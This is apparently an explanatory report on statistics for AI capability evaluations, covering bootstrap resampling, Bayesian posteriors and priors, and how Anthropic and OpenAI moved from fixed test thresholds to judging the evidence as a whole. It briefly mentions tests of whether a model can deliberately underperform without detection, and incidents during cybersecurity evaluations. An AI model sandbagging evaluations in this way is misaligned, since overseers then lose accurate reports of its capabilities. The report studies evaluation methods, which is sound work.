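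The main argument for the bootstrap is that the same procedure works for different metrics. The job-search company Indeed made this argument on its engineering blog in July 2026. A standard error formula may stop working when the metric or the data collection method changes, and sometimes nobody has derived a replacement. Indeed's example is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Statisticians published a standard error for kappa in 1969, but Indeed knows of no clean extension to a model that answers each question several times. With the bootstrap, the analyst calculates kappa instead of accuracy in step 3. The analyst can also substitute average cost or response time, for which a few very large values can make the normal curve a poor fit.

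If items are related, only step 2 needs to change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, includes a biology test with 156 questions about 52 laboratory protocols, three for each. To account for the link between questions about the same protocol, an analyst can draw 52 protocols with replacement and keep each protocol's three questions together.

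Indeed did something similar with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to compare two ways of prompting a model. Each model answered every question five times after reasoning step by step and five times directly. Indeed then resampled whole questions, keeping all ten answers to each question together. Step-by-step reasoning raised the maths score of Gemma 3 12B by 42.3 points, with an interval of 39.3 to 45.1. For Qwen 2.5 7B on biology, the difference was −0.6 points, with an interval of −2.9 to 1.8, so it is unclear which prompt was better.

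For plain accuracy, Indeed sees no overall advantage in either the bootstrap or the normal approximation. It differs from Miller mainly on the default, since Miller would resample only in complicated cases and Indeed prefers to use one method for everything.

### What the share of resamples measures

The simulation is unnecessary for plain accuracy because the answer has a formula. When 85 of the 100 results are right, each draw picks a right one with probability 0.85. The analyst puts each result back before the next draw, so the draws are independent. The number of right answers in a resample therefore follows the binomial distribution exactly, and as the number of resamples grows, the share that reach the threshold settles at

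$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\hat p)\ \ge\ tn\big)$$

where Bin(n, p̂) is the number of right answers from a model with accuracy p̂ on n items. This is the clearing probability with observed accuracy in place of true accuracy, which is why it gives the familiar 0.93. About 4% of resamples score exactly 80%, so the share *above* 80% is only 0.89.

The table compares these shares with the posterior probability and the p-value for several results, always with a threshold of 80%.

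| Result | Resamples at or above 80% | Resamples above 80% | Posterior probability (uniform prior) | Exact one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 out of 100 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 85 out of 100 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 87 out of 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.047 |
| 19 out of 20 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.069 |
| 20 out of 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.012 |

The share of bootstrap resamples that reach the threshold is not a posterior probability, because each resample behaves like a test of a model with 85% accuracy and the calculation uses no prior. The two tend to differ little on long tests. For 820 right answers out of 1,000, the share of resamples that reach 80% is 0.95 and the posterior probability is 0.94.

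The share is the chance that a model with 85% accuracy would score 80 or more. It therefore also differs from the p-value, which is the chance that a model with 80% accuracy would score 85 or more. The two calculations are the same only when the model scores exactly 80.

Using the share of bootstrap resamples that reach a threshold as a significance test gives the wrong error rate. Suppose an evaluator passes any model for which at least 95% of resamples reach 80% accuracy. On a 100-item test, a model then needs 86 correct answers to pass, the same as with the Wald bound. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% would pass 8% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

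The problem is worst for perfect scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, there are no wrong answers to draw, so every resample scores 100%. The bootstrap then gives a 100% chance that accuracy exceeds 80%, or even 99%. But a model with 90% accuracy gets 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time, and the exact 95% lower bound is only 86%. The bootstrap still overstates the probability at 19 out of 20, where 99.7% of resamples score at least 80% but an exact test at the 5% level does not reject an accuracy of 80%.

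GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all 41 flaws in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Resampling the 41 results would give a zero-width interval at 100%. If the 41 were a random sample of such flaws, the exact lower bound on the share for which the model would earn full marks would be 93%.

### Comparing test sizes for one model

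Resampling can also help a developer decide how long a test should be. Suppose a fixed model answered 820 items correctly from a pool of 1,000. For each candidate test size, the developer draws thousands of random subsets from the pool and plots the share on which the model scores at least 80%. This requires no new runs of the model, and the curve shows how often a shorter test would have led to the same conclusion as the whole pool.

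The shape of the curve depends on how the developer draws the subsets. If they draw with replacement, the share for size n is the binomial probability P(Bin(n, 0.82) ≥ 0.8n). If they draw without replacement, no item can appear twice in a subset, and the number of right answers follows the *hypergeometric distribution*.

| Subset size (n) | Share reaching 80%, with replacement | Share reaching 80%, without replacement | Finite-pool factor |
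|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.93 | above 0.999 | 0.20 |
| 900 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the factor by which drawing without replacement shrinks the variance of the subset's accuracy. To see where it comes from, let N be the size of the pool and σ² = p̂(1 − p̂) the variance of a single draw. Each right answer that comes out leaves fewer right answers behind, so any two draws have a slightly negative covariance, c. Someone who draws all N items always gets the same total, so the variance of that total must be zero:

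$$N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\,c = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{\sigma^2}{N-1}$$

The variance of the accuracy on a subset of n items is then

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,c}{n^2} \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

The factor reduces the standard deviation by about 5% when the subset is a tenth of the pool and by about 29% when it is half the pool. When n = N, the standard deviation is zero.

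This makes the curve look far more certain than the evidence justifies. Every 900-item subset passes, because the model got only 180 items wrong in the whole pool and an 80% threshold allows 180 errors in 900 items. Any two subsets of that size also share at least 800 items, so we should expect them to agree. Yet the full result of 820 correct out of 1,000 narrowly fails the exact test.

Drawing without replacement is correct when the claim is only about the pool, for instance when a regulator wants to know whether 200 of its questions would lead to the same verdict as all 1,000. If the pool is a sample from a wider population, drawing with replacement is better. The resulting curve gives a probability of 0.89 that the model would reach 80% on a new 500-item test, but it treats the pool score of 82% as the model's true accuracy. That score has a standard error of 1.2 points, so its 95% interval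 runs from 79.6% to 84.4%. The probability of reaching 80% would be 0.44 if the true accuracy were at the lower end of that interval and above 0.99 if it were at the upper end.

If true accuracy is slightly below the threshold but the pool score is above it by chance, the curve rises towards one as the test gets longer, while the real probability of clearing the threshold falls towards zero. For planning, it is safer to plot several curves, each for a different assumed accuracy, which requires only the binomial formula.

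### Resampling items, runs or both

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often run it several times on each item. The *two-level bootstrap* is meant to capture variation both across items and across runs of the same item. It draws items with replacement and then, for each item drawn, draws from that item's runs with replacement.

This sounds thorough, but it counts the variation between runs twice. Let σ_B² be the variance between items in the model's chance of success, σ_W² the average variance between runs on the same item, and k the number of runs per item. The variance of the overall accuracy is

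$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{k}\right)$$

An item's average over k runs is noisy, so the differences between item averages already reflect both variance terms. Drawing whole items, with all their runs attached, therefore reproduces the full variance. Also redrawing the runs within each item adds close to another σ_W²/k inside the brackets when k is large. In Indeed's simulations with 200 items and five runs per item, drawing both items and runs gave intervals about 31% wider than drawing whole items, the method Indeed recommends. The difference nearly disappears if the model almost always gives the same answer to the same question, since σ_W² is then close to zero.

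Indeed also warns against reducing each item's runs to a majority vote, unless the deployed system will take such a vote. If a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.75, the majority of three runs is correct with probability 0.84. Majority voting would therefore tend to put the model above an 80% threshold that its single answers miss, and resampling would not reveal that the votes had replaced single answers.

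The benefit of extra runs varies a lot. In the MMLU-Pro comparison on maths questions, going from one run to five narrowed the interval for the difference between prompts by 54% for Qwen 3 8B but only 3% for Gemma 3 12B. Most of Qwen's variation came from differences between runs, which averaging reduces, whereas most of Gemma's came from differences between questions. Indeed suggests starting with three or five runs per item, partly because this is enough to estimate which kind of variation dominates.

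### How OpenAI's system cards use the bootstrap

In the system card for its o3-mini model, OpenAI (2025) reports intervals for *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds. By default, it treats the set of problems as fixed and resamples only the attempts at each one, so the intervals reflect σ_W² but leave out σ_B². If a model always solves the same 85 of 100 problems, every resample scores 85% and the interval has no width. If the model instead has an 85% chance of solving each problem, the interval is about as wide as one from resampling problems, provided there are enough attempts.

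OpenAI acknowledges that the method can understate uncertainty on very small datasets because it does not capture all the variation between problems. OpenAI also notes that the intervals can be too tight when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. This is the perfect-score problem on a smaller scale. A model that solves a given problem 95% of the time will succeed on all four attempts about 81% of the time, in which case that problem adds nothing to the width of the interval. With only one attempt per problem, the width is always zero. OpenAI (2025) describes the same procedure and limits in its card for o3 and o4-mini, published that April.

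If the claim is about a wider population of problems, the warning about very small datasets should apply to larger ones too. Both variance terms shrink in proportion to 1/n, so for a given number of attempts per problem, omitting one term makes the interval too narrow by the same percentage on 1,000 problems as on 50, although the error in percentage points is smaller on 1,000. If the claim is about exactly the problems in the dataset, the interval should not include σ_B².

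By September 2026, OpenAI's practice was more mixed. The text of the capability assessment in the GPT-6 Astra card compares single scores with thresholds and does not describe a bootstrap. Elsewhere, the card gives Wilson intervals for tests of whether the model can deliberately underperform without detection. It also includes a bootstrap interval from the UK AI Security Institute for how well the model solves maths problems without written reasoning.

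Resampling can sometimes add little to a threshold comparison. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% (equivalent to 38 right answers), or 90.00% (equivalent to 54) if refusals count as right. Fewer than 1% of resamples would reach the threshold if refusals count as wrong, and more than 99% would if they count as right. OpenAI counts them as right to get a conservative upper bound on the model's capability, which puts the model above the threshold. The result depends almost entirely on how refusals are scored, and a bootstrap interval around either score would not reflect that choice.

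## Bayesian probabilities that accuracy exceeds the threshold

A reader who learns that a model got 85 out of 100 items right usually wants to know how likely it is that the model's true accuracy is above 80%. Bayesians argue that a posterior probability answers this question and that p-values and confidence levels do not, because only the posterior is the probability of the claim given the score. Calculating that probability from the score requires Bayes' rule, which needs a prior. On this view, someone who subtracts the p-value from 1 and reports 0.87 has unknowingly adopted the odd prior described earlier.

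A decision-maker can also combine a posterior probability directly with the harm from each kind of error. Suppose that approving a model below the threshold would do nine times as much harm as rejecting one above it. If q is the posterior probability that the model is above the threshold, the expected harm is 9(1 − q) for approval and q for rejection, so approval does less expected harm only when q is above 0.9. A posterior probability of 0.88 is slightly too low for approval. The 5% error rate of a classical test cannot replace q in this calculation.

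The 0.88 is also a long-run frequency, but only if the true accuracies of the models that people test are uniform between 0 and 100%. In that case, 88% of the models that score exactly 85 out of 100 have a true accuracy above 80%. If true accuracies follow a different distribution, the share will be different.

### Updating a beta prior

The usual prior for an accuracy is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The numbers a and b set its shape, and a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior. If the model gets k of n items right, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of that result:

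$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\times p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}=p^{a+k-1}(1-p)^{b+n-k-1}$$

The product is another beta distribution, with the number of right answers, k, added to a and the number of wrong answers, n − k, added to b. The prior therefore acts like a batch of imaginary items that the model has already answered. Based on simulations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either this posterior with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval for small tests. The middle 95% of the posterior is a *credible interval*. With a uniform prior and 85 right answers out of 100, it runs from about 77% to 91%, and given that prior, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies inside it.

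With the uniform prior, 85 right and 15 wrong give Beta(86, 16). The posterior probability that accuracy exceeds 80% is the area under this curve to the right of 0.8:

$$P(p>0.8\mid \text{data})=\frac{101!}{85!\,15!}\int_{0.8}^{1}p^{85}(1-p)^{15}\,dp$$

Software can evaluate the integral, but a binomial sum gives exactly the same answer. Imagine drawing 101 random numbers between 0 and 1 and sorting them. The 86th smallest follows the distribution Beta(86, 16). It is above 0.8 only if at most 85 of the 101 numbers fall below 0.8, and each number does so with probability 0.8. Hence

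$$P(p>0.8\mid \text{data})=P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(101,0.8)\le 85\big)=1-P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(101,0.8)\ge 86\big)$$

The chances of exactly 86, 87, 88 and 89 are 0.045, 0.031, 0.020 and 0.012. These and the smaller terms that follow add up to 0.119, so the posterior probability is 1 − 0.119 = 0.881.

That sum is also the one-sided p-value for 86 right out of 101. The posterior probability under a uniform prior is therefore one minus the p-value the model would have got with one more item on the test, answered correctly. This is why 0.88 and 0.87 are so close. The gap is wider on a very short test, where one extra right answer changes the p-value more.

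The same formula works for a single question that a model answers many times. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to search the web. In one run, the agent answered 17 correctly, but after repeated runs, the most likely number of questions on which its success rate exceeded 90% was six. The threshold can also come from other models. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) calculates the posterior probability that a new model's ability lies between those of two reference models.

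### Predicting the score on a new test

The predictive probability averages binomial probabilities over the posterior, as described earlier. With a beta posterior, this average has an exact formula. If Y is the number of right answers on a new test of m items, and A = a + k and B = b + n − k are the updated parameters, Y follows the *beta-binomial distribution*:

$$P(Y=y\mid\text{data})=\binom{m}{y}\frac{\mathrm{B}(A+y,\;B+m-y)}{\mathrm{B}(A,B)}$$

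Here B(·,·) is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. For a new test of 100 items, summing from y = 80 to 100 with A = 86 and B = 16 gives the predictive probability of 0.83 given at the start of the report. The standard deviation of the new score is 5.1 points, compared with 3.6 if true accuracy were known to be 85%.

A decision-maker needs the predictive probability when the outcome depends on the model's score on another test. Suppose a model answered 820 of 1,000 items correctly, and its developer has signed a contract that requires at least 80% on a fresh 20-item acceptance test. The posterior probability that true accuracy exceeds 80% is 0.94, but the chance of passing the acceptance test is only 0.71, so the developer should negotiate for a longer test. The posterior probability is the better guide if the buyer cares about how many mistakes the model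 will make over years of use.

Some users need a model to succeed on every task in a series. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of reliability from software engineering, which is the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure. For r tasks, the beta-binomial formula reduces to B(A + r, B)/B(A, B). If a model has answered 85 of 100 questions correctly, the probability that its next answer is correct is 86/102, or 84%, and the probability that its next ten answers are all correct is about 20%.

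### How much the prior matters

The table gives the posterior probability that accuracy exceeds 80% for a model that scores 85% on tests of three sizes. The *Jeffreys prior* puts more weight than the uniform prior on accuracies near 0 and 100%. Kher and colleagues used it for a test of refusals because they expected the model to refuse a given harmful request either nearly always or nearly never. The last three priors use results from a hypothetical earlier version of the model that scored 75% or 90% on a similar 100-item test. The evaluator adds those results to the uniform prior, either in full or scaled down to 20 items because the new version may behave differently.

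| Prior | 17 of 20 right | 85 of 100 right | 425 of 500 right | Right answers out of 100 needed for a posterior of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 87 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 87 |
| Earlier score of 75%, counted as 20 items, Beta(16, 6) | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.996 | 89 |
| Earlier score of 75%, counted as 100 items, Beta(76, 26) | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 95 |
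| Earlier score of 90%, counted as 20 items, Beta(19, 3) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.999 | 86 |

With 20 items, the prior largely determines the probability, but with 500 it hardly matters for a model this far above the threshold. The 0.47 in the middle of the table is close to one half because the evaluator gave the old and new tests equal weight, and together they contain 160 right answers out of 200, which is exactly 80%.

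Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, give the prior's share of the estimated accuracy (the posterior mean) as κ/(κ + n), where κ = a + b. They chose κ = 2, so after 31 answers the prior's share is only 6%, and moving the prior's mean from 10% to 90% shifts the estimate by less than five points. The probability of exceeding a threshold is more sensitive to the prior. With 85 right out of 100, priors with those two means give estimates only 1.6 points apart but posterior probabilities of 0.83 and 0.92, a difference an evaluator could miss by checking only that the estimate is stable.

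It is unclear whether old results make good priors. Ergun and colleagues used 17.7 million public results to set the prior mean for 79 model-benchmark pairs, leaving out benchmarks related to the one they were predicting. After they revealed up to 31 answers, the squared error of their predictions averaged 0.2003, slightly worse than the 0.1996 from a prior centred on 50%. Giving the old results the weight of 32 items instead of two raised the error to 0.229. This is a weak test of priors based on the same model's record, because 46 of the 79 pairs lacked enough such records and were given an overall average instead.

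Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, had more success in a simulation of eight models and their updated versions. Using the old versions' results as a prior improved the ranking of the new versions when each had only a few runs per question. But with 16 old runs per question, the prior slowed the ranking's improvement as new results came in. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, likewise warns that earlier scores can bias estimates for a new model towards outdated patterns. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that a few results from the new model improved predictions more than adding further old models did.

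New models usually outperform old ones, so a prior built from an old model tends to lower the probability that the new one is above the threshold. This makes the evaluation stricter when exceeding the threshold means the model is good enough to sell, but more lenient when it means the model has a dangerous capability.

### Priors that favour a verdict

Critics object that a prior lets the evaluator influence the verdict. The last column of the table shows how large that influence is. Suppose a model passes if its posterior probability is at least 0.95. The pass mark is 87 under the uniform prior, 86 under the prior based on a score of 90%, and 89 under the one that counts a score of 75% as 20 items. Under these three priors, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% would pass 4.7%, 8.0% and 1.3% of the time. A developer whose model scored 86 could therefore turn a fail under the uniform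 prior into a pass by switching to the prior based on 90% after the test. Hariri and colleagues list cherry-picked priors among possible misuses of their method, and require anyone who supplies a prior to document it and report credible intervals.

One reply is to fix a broad prior before the test. This works well with 100 items, where the uniform and Jeffreys priors give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.90. It works less well with 20, where they give 0.63 and 0.70 and neither prior is clearly more neutral. Another reply is to publish a table like the one above, so that a sceptical regulator can use the row whose prior is closest to their own view. This helps only if the table includes a prior the regulator would accept.

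*Imprecise probability* replaces the single prior with a set of priors and reports the lowest and highest posterior probabilities they produce. Suppose the set contains every beta prior with a and b between 1 and 3. The posterior probability always rises with the number of imaginary right answers and falls with the number of imaginary wrong ones, so Beta(1, 3) gives the lowest value and Beta(3, 1) the highest. For a score of 85%, the probability that accuracy exceeds 80% is then between 0.31 and 0.70 on 20 items, between 0.77 and 0.90 on 100, and between 0.996 and 0.998 on 500. A cautious regulator can act on the lower figure, which on 100 items reaches 0.95 only at 89 right answers.

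Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this idea to several kinds of task at once. Their model groups related tasks, such as two kinds of coding problem, and uses results on one to help estimate reliability on the other. The assessor supplies ranges for the average reliability in each group and for how similar the tasks are, and the method turns these into a range of posterior distributions.

In a simulation with 1,900 items across four kinds of task, the true overall reliability was 58.6%. When the assessor knew the correct mix of tasks, the set of priors gave posterior medians from 57.4% to 58.2%, and a separate uniform prior for each kind of task gave 57.8%. Allowing for the set of priors widened the 90% interval only from 5.8 to 6.5 percentage points. The 90% interval contained the true reliability, but the range of medians did not, because that range reflects disagreement between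 priors and not sampling error. With 1,900 items, the simulation is weak evidence about short tests, where priors matter most.

Someone still has to choose the set of priors. If it includes priors of unlimited strength, the posterior probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever the score, so a useful set has to limit how strong its priors can be. It is also easy to make mistakes when translating an expert's belief into a set. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues represent a belief that average reliability is between 80% and 90% by letting a range from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4, but this set includes a = 8 with b = 4, a prior whose mean is 67%. Although the approach does not remove the evaluator's influence, it improves on a single unexplained prior by making that influence visible and limiting it.

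### Rankings in *Don't Pass@k*

Hariri and colleagues use posteriors mainly to rank models. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, and researchers often use it to compare models on small sets of hard problems. Hariri and colleagues propose replacing it with a posterior mean and a measure of uncertainty. They give each question its own uniform prior, update it with the results of the model's repeated attempts, and average the posterior means across questions to get the overall score. For answers with more than two grades, they replace the beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends it to several categories.

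The main experiment compared 11 models on problems from four mathematics competitions, with 80 runs per question. The ranking after all 80 runs served as the reference. The researchers resampled the runs 100,000 times to estimate how many it took for a ranking to match the reference and keep matching it. On the HMMT 2025 problems, this took 44 runs on average with the posterior mean and about 70 with the best version of Pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the averages were 27 and about 49. The posterior mean's ranking was close to the reference much sooner, with a rank correlation above 0.9 after ten runs on all four problem sets.

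An exact ranking could still take more than 80 runs. The paper's text says that rankings on AIME 2025 did not settle within 80 runs, although a figure caption says they did. With 20 models, the rankings did not settle on any of the four sets. Much of the difficulty comes from models with nearly equal accuracy. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. The better one ranked higher 84% of the time after 80 runs, and reaching 95% took about 199 runs. Hariri and colleagues therefore advise giving models the same rank when the difference between them is small relative to its uncertainty.

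The comparison with Pass@k is somewhat circular, because the reference ranking is based on average accuracy. Pass@8 gives a high score to a model that solves many problems occasionally, so it could converge to a different ranking without being wrong. The paper's simulation of 11 models with known accuracies is fairer evidence. In that simulation, all the measures eventually matched the true ranking, but Pass@k took longer.

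The faster convergence owes nothing to Bayesian updating, since plain average accuracy gives exactly the same rankings. If a model gets question i right in $k_i$ of N runs, the posterior mean for that question under a uniform prior is $(k_i+1)/(N+2)$. Averaging over the M questions gives

$$\mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{k_i+1}{N+2}=\frac{1}{N+2}+\frac{N}{N+2}\,\bar a$$

where $\bar a$ is the model's average accuracy. Every model gets the same constant and the same positive multiplier, so a higher average always means a higher posterior mean. This requires equal numbers of runs. On a single question, 9 right out of 10 is a higher average than 89 out of 100, but the posterior means are 83% and 88%, which reverses the order.

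A prior that leaves rankings unchanged can still badly distort a comparison with a fixed threshold. Suppose a model answers 100 questions once each and gets 85 right. With N = 1, the formula gives a posterior mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the probability that average accuracy exceeds 80% is practically zero. A single uniform prior on overall accuracy gives a probability of 0.88 for the same answers. The results differ because 100 independent uniform priors, one per question, amount to a strong belief that average accuracy is 50%, give or take about three points. If the model kept getting 85% of answers right, it would need more than 12 runs per question before its posterior mean rose above 80%. An evaluator with few runs per question should put the broad prior on overall accuracy, or use a statistical model like that of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, in which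 related groups of questions share a prior that the data can update.

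## Judging the evidence as a whole instead of applying a numeric threshold

Confidence bounds, resampling and posterior probabilities all concern accuracy on a particular kind of question. A safety decision usually depends on something harder to observe, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers can't safely test that directly, so they use a *proxy*, a score they expect to rise and fall with that capability. Some evaluators conclude that the probability of crossing a score threshold should not decide a safety question by itself. They would have experts weigh the scores alongside other evidence, such as laboratory trials and users' experience with the model.

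### When a 99% probability settles little

Suppose a model correctly answers 830 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, and the threshold is 80%. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that its true accuracy exceeds 80% is 0.99. But the evaluator wants to know whether the model could guide a novice through real laboratory work, which also involves noticing mistakes and working out why an experiment failed.

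Getting from the score to the capability takes a second use of Bayes' rule, with inputs that the test does not supply. Say the evaluator gave the model a 0.30 probability of having the capability before the test, and believes that 95% of models with the capability have an accuracy above 80%. The evaluator also needs to know how many models *without* the capability are that accurate. If the share is 60%, then for a model known to be above 80%,

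$$P(\text{capable}\mid \text{above }80\%)=\frac{0.95\times 0.30}{0.95\times 0.30+0.60\times 0.70}=0.40$$

The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of models without the capability that are above 80% | Probability of the capability if accuracy is above 80% | Probability of the capability if accuracy is not above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
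| 95% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A test with ten times as many questions and the same score would remove nearly all of the remaining 1% doubt about accuracy. In the 60% row, this would raise the probability of the capability from 0.401 to 0.404. But that probability varies between 0.30 and 0.80 depending on the row, and the evaluator can't determine which row is right by adding more questions of the same kind. The evaluator would need different evidence, such as a trial in which novices attempt the work with help from models whose scores are known.

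A longer test also doesn't fix poor *elicitation*, where testers fail to bring out what a model can do. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind recalculated a score for AI research ability to allow the model several attempts, and it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they were bad, so they don't show the typical error. But the changes are much larger than the sampling error on 1,000 questions, which is about 2.3 percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

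Adding test items reduces the uncertainty from the evaluator's choice of questions and from luck in the answers, but not the uncertainty from weak elicitation, test questions in the training data, or the unknown link between the score and the capability. A posterior probability of 0.99 accounts for only the first two sources unless the analyst has included the others in the statistical model.

### Rule-in and rule-out thresholds

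Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to call some of its safety tests "rule-out" or "rule-in" evaluations. In a *rule-out* evaluation, a score below a set level is evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. This works if nearly every model with the capability would score higher. In a *rule-in* evaluation, a score above a set level is evidence that the model has the capability. This works only if few models without the capability would score that high.

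A test can be good at ruling out a capability but bad at confirming it. In the 60% row of the table, an accuracy of 80% or less cuts the probability of the capability from 0.30 to 0.05, but a higher accuracy raises it only to 0.40. In 2025, Anthropic made a similar argument about a set of hacking exercises, in a passage that Stein-Perlman quotes. A model that could not do the exercises was unlikely to be much help in a serious cyberattack, so failure could rule out the danger. Consistent success was probably a minimum requirement for such help, and a model might need other abilities too.

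Tests used to rule out risk stop working as models improve. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy, it explained that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low, but the passes weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a large trial of real laboratory work, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

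The same thing happened with tests of whether Claude could do AI research on its own. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task where the threshold was 100-fold. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model was below the relevant capability level. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its system for making the decision had broken down.

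### How Anthropic came to rely less on thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, matched capability levels with required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be very expensive for Anthropic.

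In 2024, Anthropic began to rely less on fixed tests when judging models against its thresholds. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the October 2024 version replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic's reasons were that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real concern required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation was not good enough to determine how big the buffer should be.

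Individual tests kept their numeric thresholds for some time. In a comparison of AI developers, the Future of Life Institute listed rule-in and rule-out thresholds among the metrics for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025. Under this system, doubt could lead to stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out the need.

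The larger change came in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy still lists capability thresholds but describes them in words, and Anthropic wrote that it could not give very specific detail in advance about which evaluations would show that a model had passed one. In April, in the first system card under the new policy, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it still had to say whether a model had crossed each threshold, but that it would put less emphasis on ruling levels in or out and more on the overall risk. Anthropic therefore no longer treats a cut-off on a particular test as the main way to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

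In the April card, Anthropic used several kinds of evidence instead of the cut-offs to judge whether Mythos Preview could help experts create new biological weapons. Specialists compared the model with human experts of varying ability. Anthropic also ran a trial with biology PhD graduates and compared the model's work on biological sequences with that of top performers in the US labour market. It concluded that the model fell short because it was weak in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. A multiple-choice test could easily miss all three weaknesses. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 used the same kind of argument, noting that the new model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

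The best argument for judging the evidence as a whole is that it allows the use of evidence closer to the question that matters. It also allows the use of evidence that nobody planned to collect. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. A rule based only on a test score would have left those incidents out.

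Evidence that is closer to the question can be less reliable. Anthropic wrote that its overall conclusion about Mythos Preview involved "judgment calls", because the model had saturated many of the most objective tests. The remaining evidence included trends in performance, which Anthropic called very noisy, and reports from its staff, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable.

### The case for fixing a threshold first

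An evaluator who sees a result before deciding what counts as dangerous can nearly always find a reason to say the result isn't dangerous. Choosing a threshold in advance makes this harder and lets outsiders check whether the evaluator applied it.

Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons shows why critics worry. The February 2026 version covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description if it was read very literally, because they made such teams more productive in general. Anthropic argued that this reading missed the risks the policy was about, concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably change the wording.

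Under the wording Anthropic introduced in May, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for expertise that perhaps only hundreds of specialists have. The revision also lowered the scale of harm required, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse, so it did not only loosen the threshold. The original wording was poor, and Anthropic disclosed the problem, but the company still changed a safety threshold after a model had arguably met it as written.

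The threshold for automated AI research had three versions in under five months. In February, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under the July version, one way to cross it is for the overall pace of progress to double for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. If AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow progress by as much, the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold has proved difficult to pin down.

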